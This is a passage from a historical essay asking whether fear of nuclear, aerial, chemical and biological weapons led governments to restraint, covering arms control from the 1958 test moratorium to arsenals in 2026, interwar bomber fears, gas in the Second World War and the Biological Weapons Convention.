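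Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, accepted the experts' conclusion that supervising a test ban was technically possible. He offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did. After a rush of last-minute tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped in November 1958 and did not resume for almost three years. This was restraint without a treaty, and for the United States at least, it followed from a documented fear of the arms race.

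The three governments failed to make the halt permanent, mainly because they could not agree on inspections. American scientists reported in 1959 that underground tests would be harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. They were wrong, partly because they had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the secrecy of the work hid the error for years. By the end of 1962 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year. American officials wanted eight to ten, and Kennedy would consider five. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the kind of fear Coe and Vaynman's model describes.

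By then the moratorium was over. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had already proposed one, but the governments acted only after they had experienced the problem. The hotline is probably the clearest case of fear of war producing an agreement. It was also easy to agree on, since it cost little and didn't require either side to give up weapons.

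The crisis also made both leaders more interested in a test ban, according to Burr and Montford. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying that both sides had a "mutually deep interest" in peace and in stopping the arms race. He promised the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

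The United States had offered several times since 1959 to agree to a test ban that exempted underground tests, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. He then accepted, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The change came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, which supports the claim that fear of war mattered. But Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also getting worse. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese, who were determined to test a bomb.

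Kennedy was worried about China too, and told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev was not interested. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1963), Kennedy said the treaty would reduce tension, fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and would strengthen American security. Because the speech was meant to win over the public, it cannot show which of these reasons mattered most to him.

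The treaty's terms fit the fear of fallout much better than the fear of an arms race. The yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which include the two bombs dropped on Japan, add up to these totals for the three countries that negotiated the treaty.

| United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 1945–63 | 1964–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in the atmosphere or under water | 457 | 0 |
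| Underground explosions | 136 | 1,199 |
| Average number a year | 31 | 41 |

The treaty reduced the danger from fallout but left the weapons programmes almost untouched. France and China did not join and carried out another 69 tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support the treaty in the Senate, and they did so only on conditions about future testing. The public campaign succeeded, but by reducing the fallout that frightened people, it also made further testing easier.

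### Stopping the spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was based on the belief that nuclear war would become more likely as more countries got the bomb. Ireland had argued this at the United Nations since 1958, and Kennedy had made his alarming forecast in 1963. After China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, what to do. In January 1965 the committee recommended that the United States try much harder to stop the spread, even where this upset its allies.

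The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to discourage West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a way of giving the West Germans one, and would not sign a nonproliferation treaty that permitted it. President Johnson gave up the plan, and the two superpowers then drafted most of the treaty together. Countries began signing it in July 1968.

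Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith about ending the arms race. The treaty restrained other countries immediately, while any limits on the superpowers' own weapons depended on later negotiations.

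Fear of war and ordinary self-interest were both reasons to want this treaty. In August 1962 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador that both their countries would be better off if no other country developed nuclear weapons. That would have been true even if neither had worried about a catastrophe, because a small state with nuclear weapons would be much harder to coerce. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, but it does little to show that fear made them limit their own weapons.

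### The argument against missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists thought that such a defence would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country believes that it can deter an attack only if 200 of its warheads would reach their targets. If the enemy's defence stops a share q of them, it must be able to launch

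200 / (1 − q).

A country that wants 200 warheads to get through a rival's defence needs 400 if the defence stops half and 800 if it stops three-quarters. A cautious government that does not know how good the defence is will prepare for the higher figure. If the defence then stops only a quarter of the 800, 600 get through, three times as many as if the rival had built no defence. A poor defence could therefore leave the country that built it worse off.

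Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to accept this argument. Jensen (2021) writes that the Cuban crisis convinced McNamara that nobody could control a limited nuclear war. After that, he relied on each side's ability to destroy the other in retaliation, which an effective missile defence would threaten.

In June 1967 McNamara and Johnson made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was indignant and thought it obvious that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet soon after talks on limiting weapons began in 1969, the Soviet side pressed for limits on missile defence first.

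The political scientist Emanuel Adler offered one answer in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), which traced the idea of arms control to American thinkers of around 1960. Some took jobs under Kennedy, so their theory became government policy, and American officials and scientists then taught it to their Soviet counterparts. Matthew Evangelista followed the Soviet side more closely in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence to a sceptical Soviet audience. Discussion continued there and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. The Soviet participants included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences with access to senior officials.

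Evangelista argued that the structure of the Soviet state affected what such a network could do. It was very hard to get a foreign idea to the few people at the top, but hardly anyone could block one that reached them. American scientists could reach officials easily, but so could their opponents, and Congress had a vote.

The argument against missile defences at first failed to persuade Soviet leaders, even when it came from Andrei Sakharov, one of their own trusted bomb designers. In July 1967, a month after the Glassboro summit, he wrote to the party leadership in favour of the American proposal to halt missile defences and asked to publish an article about it, but the leadership refused.

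Other circumstances changed before the Soviet position on missile defence did. Soviet engineers had trouble with the system they were building around Moscow, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one. Richard Nixon's plan for an American system survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. Voters near several cities had objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, more from fear of accidents than of an arms race. Adler and Evangelista show convincingly how the argument spread. They have less evidence that it decided the matter, since an expensive defence that might not work was easy to give up anyway.

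### What the 1972 agreements left free

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

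The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was replacing 550 of its single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three, which added 1,100 warheads without any new launchers. It was also fitting 31 submarines with missiles that could carry about ten warheads each, or nearly 5,000 in all. According to American estimates of the time, the United States had roughly 5,700 long-range warheads in 1972 and 9,200 by 1979, while the Soviet total doubled from about 2,500 to 5,000.

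The American government had justified these multiple warheads as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. If that had been their only purpose, the ABM Treaty should have ended the programme, but the government also wanted them for other reasons, including hitting more targets. Although the scientists had persuaded it to give up missile defence, they had not persuaded it to give up the multiple warheads.

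### Nuclear winter

Fear rose again around 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the breakdown of détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues gave a new reason for fear in the journal *Science*. They calculated that after a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block most of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere, and temperatures on land might fall to between −15°C and −25°C. This "nuclear winter" could kill people in countries that no bomb had hit. A successful first strike might therefore destroy the attacker, even if the enemy never fired back. In the worked game, nuclear winter raised the expected loss for both sides equally.

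Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found summer cooling of perhaps 10–15°C, which they thought was better called "nuclear autumn". That would still ruin harvests, but they considered human extinction extremely unlikely. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer climate model and found that the smoke would stay up for years. In their largest case, the global average temperature fell by 7–8°C. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. The first paper was therefore too confident about the size of the effect, but it had identified a real danger.

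Soviet scientists ran their own models of nuclear winter, and Yevgeny Velikhov, one of the physicists who publicised the results, later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2000 Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was recalling events from more than ten years earlier, and by then it reflected well on him to have listened to the scientists.

Ronald Reagan also mentioned the idea in a 1985 interview, but it cannot explain why he first turned against nuclear war. He had said in a radio address in April 1982, twenty months before the *Science* paper, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

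### The freeze movement

Reagan gave that address while Americans were organising against the arms race on a scale not seen since the campaign against fallout. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was easy to understand and did not require either side to disarm alone. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved the idea in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election.

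Protesters in Western Europe also failed to stop the United States from deploying new medium-range missiles, which NATO wanted as a counter to the Soviet SS-20. The first missiles arrived in late 1983.

The movement did change what Reagan said and offered. In the same radio address he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In November 1981, during large demonstrations in Europe, he had proposed that both sides give up all their medium-range land-based missiles. Some officials behind this "zero option" expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would let the United States win over European opinion without giving anything up. The proposal became the basis of a treaty six years later.

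### The war scare of 1983

In the autumn of 1983 the Soviet leadership feared an American attack, partly because, according to an essay in Claremont Review of Books, American bombers had since 1981 flown straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, and submarines had surfaced near Soviet bases. This fear was making nuclear war more likely, because Soviet intelligence was running a large operation, RYaN, to look for signs of a coming attack, partly so that Moscow could strike first.

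On 1 September 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Later that month Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds, and he waited until radar showed none. In November NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, advised his commander not to respond in kind.

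According to the essay, Soviet suspicion of an attack "hardened into certainty" during the exercise. A secret American review in 1990 also treated the danger as serious. But in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles found little sign that Soviet leaders believed an attack was imminent. The evidence that they generally feared the United States is much stronger than the evidence that they nearly launched their missiles that week.

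Reagan's diary shows that he shared the fear of nuclear war. On 10 October 1983 he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. The following January he gave a much friendlier speech about relations with Moscow, though his staff had already been planning a change of tone. The diary is far better evidence than his memoirs because he wrote it privately and at the time.

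Reagan had proposed the ban in the 1987 treaty two years before he saw the film, so the Claremont essay goes too far when it says that the film led directly to the treaty. Fear also led him to announce the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against missiles, in March 1983. The programme got in the way of agreement, and the ABM Treaty's negotiators had expected defences of this sort to drive an arms race.

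### Why Reagan and Gorbachev reached a treaty

Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in November he and Reagan repeated Reagan's sentence together in Geneva. At Reykjavik in October 1986, according to the American record, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do that. The talks then broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Because the Reykjavik exchange was private, it is very hard to argue that either leader's dislike of nuclear weapons was only for show.

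In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from missile defence. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads, but the treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles.

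Reagan's admirers credit American strength, which does explain why the bargain attracted Moscow. The new missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory in minutes, so Moscow had a strong reason to trade its SS-20s for their removal, and it accepted the zero option only after NATO had deployed its missiles. But three Soviet leaders in a row had refused the bargain while facing those missiles or the prospect of them, so American strength alone does not explain why a fourth accepted.

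Soviet economic need better explains some of Gorbachev's urgency. In October 1986, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, that without concessions the country would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already at the limit of its strength. But the treaty saved little money. Gorbachev needed a less hostile relationship with the West so that he could cut spending elsewhere, and a treaty on the missiles was a good first step.

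The historian Lawrence Wittner has made the fullest case for the protesters' influence. History News Network's *Bye Bye, World* states it most broadly, arguing that public campaigns brought about the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later the INF Treaty, the arms cuts of the 1990s and the end of the Cold War. It also argues that governments went back to their old habits when protest died down.

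Public fear of nuclear war explains the test ban fairly well but the later agreements much less well. The largest demonstrations took place between 1981 and 1983, when the Soviet Union was rejecting the zero option. The deepest cuts came in the 1990s, long after most of the protests had ended. The protest movement helped get the zero option proposed and made it politically damaging for Western governments to refuse to negotiate, but it could not make a Soviet leader accept the proposal.

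Evangelista gave scientists some of the credit for Gorbachev's choices. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and in 1986 he allowed American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which helped weaken the old objection to foreign inspectors. But his willingness to take risks for restraint was not enough without American cooperation. Unlike in 1958, the United States did not respond by stopping its own tests. It carried out 14 in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

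Gorbachev's arrival was the largest change before the INF Treaty. The scientists, the protesters and American pressure had not moved his predecessors far enough, but he feared nuclear war and needed relief from the arms race. Reagan shared that fear and had already made an offer Gorbachev could accept. Fear of war therefore contributed more to the INF Treaty than to SALT I, although it probably would not have been enough without Soviet weakness.

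### From the peak to 2026

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to about 12,187. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and neither side saw much use for weapons built for a war with the other. Krepon likewise writes that diplomacy overtook the arms race only when that collapse was near. Fear of war was greatest while the stockpile was growing and had faded by the time of the biggest cuts.

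The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number available for use at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that this number rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. China has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either.

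The agreements have lasted unevenly.

| Agreement | What it limited | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of the bomb to new states | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
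| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Never came into force |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range weapons, with 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

The comprehensive test ban has had a large effect even though it has never become binding. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* shows that only North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since 1998. But the treaty cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

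According to Lewis and Stein, the United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months after New START ran out. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). China has long refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

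In November the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise is in the same paragraph of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) as Reagan's sentence. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times. When Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the sentence in 1985, their negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva for eight months.

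## Did fear restrain bombers, poison gas and germ weapons?

Governments had several reasons to sign the nuclear treaties, so it is hard to tell how much fear contributed. People also feared bombers, poison gas and germ weapons, with very different results. Governments failed to limit bombers, kept gas almost entirely off European battlefields in the Second World War, and banned germ weapons in a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. If fear led to restraint, governments should have shown the most restraint with whichever of these weapons people dreaded most.

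### The knock-out blow

German air raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to the official figures in *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). Many British writers came to believe that the next war would be vastly worse. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, credits P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, with popularising the idea of a "knock-out blow" in newspaper articles of 1922. In this scenario, thousands of bombers would attack the great cities at once with explosives, incendiaries and gas, and terrified civilians would force their government to surrender within days or weeks.

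On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and the most powerful member of Britain's coalition government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He said that a town's defenders might have to search a hundred cubic miles of cloud for a few aircraft, and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

In a less famous part of the speech, which the air-power history blog Airminded (2007) reprints in full, Baldwin said that fear might deter people from war but was "much more likely to make them want to increase armaments". He wanted to abolish air forces if possible, but doubted that a promise not to bomb would hold on its own, because a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had. Winston Churchill complained the following March that the speech had caused alarm without pointing to a solution,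 according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

### Where the figure of 600,000 deaths came from

The government's private forecasts were just as frightening. In *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, Richard Titmuss traced them to a 1924 Air Staff calculation, based on the raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. As the Air Staff's estimates of German strength rose, officials multiplied each new estimate of bomb tonnage by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty came from.

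That year a government committee assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties a ton, that would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. Another department later raised the estimate to 72 casualties a ton, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, since coffins would need too much timber. Psychiatrists warned of three mental casualties for every physical one, or three to four million cases of panic and hysteria in six months.

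*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Pre-war assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50–72 | 15–20 in large cities |
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Civilian deaths in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

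Shelters and evacuation explain part of the difference, so the warnings did some good. But these measures cannot explain why so few bombs fell. The planners had overestimated the German air force and based their estimates on a handful of old raids. They had also overlooked homelessness, which proved a much larger problem than mass death. The bombs drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian they killed.

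The forecasters were less wrong about what bombers could eventually do. Allied raids later killed several hundred thousand people in Germany. Even then, civilians did not force their government to surrender, although the theory's central claim was that they would.

### Plans to abolish the bomber

About 9.6 million people voted to abolish military aircraft in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial British referendum of 1934–35 (*Spectre and spectacle*, 2023). But *The shadow of the airliner* (2013) describes a widespread fear that even a disarmed Germany could turn its successful airlines into a bomber force. Most serious plans for abolition therefore covered civil aviation too.

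Philip Noel Baker, a disarmament expert, proposed in 1934 that the League of Nations should have its own air force of about a thousand planes. They would fly from smaller countries, such as Sweden and Spain, so that no great power could seize them. He put the cost at £20 million a year, a fifth of what European governments were spending on their own air forces. The League would need only fighters, because once national air forces were gone it would face nothing better than converted airliners. Another scheme would have handed every aircraft and aerodrome to a single company, World Airways, which could recruit no more than 10% of its staff from any one country.

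These plans closely resembled the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which also sought to take a technology with peaceful uses out of national control. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), Zaidi argues that the plans came from national enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of bombing. Some of their supporters wanted the League to have bombers too. Zaidi also argues that this debate laid the foundation for later proposals on atomic energy.

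The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, gave governments a chance to abolish military aviation. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that he did not think any government had explicitly opposed the idea (Hansard, 1934). But governments generally recognised that abolition would not work unless they could prevent the misuse of civil aircraft, and they never agreed how to do that.

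France proposed international control of civil aviation and a League police force. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French archives for a contemporary's suspicion that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all". In February 1933 Britain proposed abolishing military aircraft and controlling civil ones. According to Papers Past's *Regulation of Aviation*, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable. That April the United States, Japan, Canada and Argentina declared international control unacceptable outside Europe. Britain also wanted an exception, so that it could keep bombing rebels in places such as Iraq.

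Germany walked out of the disarmament talks in October 1933. Britain then suggested that every country should be free to have military aircraft if two more years of study produced no decision on abolishing them (*World Disarmament*, Papers Past). In June 1935, a member of Parliament asked about reviving the talks, and Anthony Eden answered that pressing for them would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935).

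### Rearmament and Munich

Baldwin's prediction that fear would produce more weapons came true within three years. Germany revealed its air force in 1935, and Britain responded by greatly expanding the Royal Air Force (RAF), which *The Air Panic of 1935* (2011) examines through the press. Some campaigners for international control changed sides. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore who had been among the most committed, wrote in 1938 that there was "no escape from the immediate necessity to rearm". He feared bombers no less than before, but he had stopped believing that an agreement could come in time, and had reached the conclusion that Truman would later reach about the hydrogen bomb.

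The same fear made ministers reluctant to fight. Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005) summarises the historian Uri Bialer's finding that ministers largely shared the fear and that it had "a material influence" on defence and foreign policy. The Cabinet minutes of 24 September 1938 support his finding. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, had just flown back from negotiating with Hitler over Czechoslovakia. He told his colleagues that as he flew up the Thames he had imagined a German bomber on the same course and asked himself how much protection the government could give the thousands of homes below. He concluded that Britain was in no position to fight a war now to prevent one later. Six days later he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia.

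In the same month, a German air force study concluded that the air force lacked the means to wage a decisive air war against Britain. Chamberlain was therefore deterred by an attack that Germany could not carry out. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* calls fear an important and neglected cause of appeasement, the policy of concessions to Germany. The minutes show that fear entered the decision, but not whether Chamberlain would have fought without it. He also hated the thought of another long war, led a country with a small army, and believed that concessions might satisfy Hitler.

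Fear of the bomber helped persuade the British government to pay for the radar and modern fighters that stopped the German air force from winning control of the sky over Britain in 1940.

### Poison gas before 1939

By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured more than a million. After 1918 many people expected cities to be bombed with gas in the next war, and by the Munich crisis Britain had about 38 million gas masks ready for its civilians.

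The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war. It let governments make and store these weapons and provided for no inspections. Britain, France and several others reserved the right to reply in kind, so for them the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first. Japan and the United States signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Japan used it in China. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history of Allied gas policy, points out that Germany and its partners knew the Western Allies had gas. The simplest case for deterrence is that Italy and Japan gassed opponents who could not retaliate in kind, while Britain and Germany, who could have gassed each other, did not.

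### Why the limit on gas held and the limit on bombing did not

Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities. At the start of the war, they had agreed not to bomb undefended civilians or use gas, and each could have retaliated if the other broke either promise. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) compared how they reacted when something went wrong.

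In May 1940 British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly without permission, and Germany did not retaliate. On 24 August twelve German aircraft missed their targets east of London and bombed the city by mistake. The damage was light, but Churchill, by then prime minister, sent about a hundred bombers towards Berlin the next day. In July he had already asked about being ready to attack Berlin by 1 September.

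Legro explains the difference by what each air force believed about how to win. The RAF had long believed in breaking enemy morale from the air. Hugh Trenchard, its early chief, claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. The German air force had planned mainly to support the army. Before the war, Churchill had doubted that bombing civilians would bring victory, but by the summer of 1940 bombing was the weapon the RAF had most prepared to use against Germany.

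Gas also caused accidents, and the armed forces on both sides tried to keep them quiet. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, killing some Germans. The German command assumed that nobody senior had ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, many from the gas, as did soldiers. The Allies censored the medical reports. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied gas store and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

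Neither the German nor the British military liked gas. German strategy relied on fast-moving tanks, and gas slowed an advance and clogged supply lines. British officers resented the chemists who had interfered in the First World War, and the RAF did not want gas bombs to replace explosives and incendiaries. Britain's response to Japanese gas use suggests that fear of retaliation was not the only reason for restraint. In 1942 the British army ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because Japan might have responded to any retaliation by gassing India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

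In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because they preferred the bombs they already had. They also had to consider retaliation against Britain, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of their restraint came from dislike of gas and how much from fear of retaliation.

A third explanation is that Germany was not ready. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that Germany could not yet deliver many of its latest gases when the war began. Early victories and shortages of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. This explains 1939 better than 1944, when Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked. One of its chemical experts had wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. That mistake may have helped to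 prevent gas warfare, whereas most of the misjudgements in this history led governments to race.

Law alone was the weakest restraint, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite the Geneva Protocol. But the ban on gas did set a clear limit, because everyone could tell the difference between some gas and none. The limit on bombing "undefended civilians" was much vaguer where factories stood next to houses.

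The threat of retaliation best explains which countries suffered gas attacks, and armies' dislike of gas helps explain why accidents did not start a gas war in Europe. Legro's theory is harder to test outside his two countries, because historians often must infer an army's beliefs from its behavior. The pattern since 1945 also fits the retaliation explanation fairly well. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), the biggest user of gas was Saddam Hussein's Iraq, mainly against Iran but also against Iraqi civilians, followed by the Assad government in Syria. Iran had little ability to reply in kind, and Syrian civilians had no means of doing so.

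### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States had made germ weapons since the Second World War. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson to review the policy on chemical and biological weapons. The following year thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve agent trial, and the deaths drew public attention to these weapons. Richard Nixon ordered a full review in 1969. Jonathan Tucker describes these events in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002).

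The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States did not need germ weapons because it already had nuclear weapons. He also argued that germ weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale, and that American research would show them how. The president's science advisers also recommended giving up germ weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not support them.

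On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced germ weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed. He warned publicly that such weapons had "potentially uncontrollable consequences", but told his speechwriter William Safire in private that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

Nixon's decision is a good example of restraint that came after scientists' advice, and their most effective argument was about American interests. Nixon believed that the United States would gain almost nothing by racing, so even a small reduction in danger justified holding back, whatever the Soviet Union did. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could work over large areas, but these weapons were of little value to the United States, mainly because it had more reliable ones.

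### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, banned developing, making and storing germ weapons. It had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Checking would have been very difficult in any case, because a plant that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment as one that grows anthrax. The United States had already decided to give up its weapons, so it seemed to risk little by signing.

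The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug organisation, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Meselson at first thought this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city that found most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

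The American decision to give up germ weapons did not persuade Moscow to do the same, and Sakharov thought that American restraint over the hydrogen bomb would not have persuaded Stalin either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too. He changed his mind only when he toured their former sites in 1991. Inspections might have corrected his belief earlier, but he was describing only his own thinking, and the officials who started the Soviet programme may have had other motives. The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons, because it still had a nuclear deterrent, while the Soviet programme killed people in Sverdlovsk when anthrax leaked from a military plant there in 1979.

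### The biologists' pause

While the Soviet programme was growing, biologists elsewhere stopped some of their experiments. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after a colleague warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

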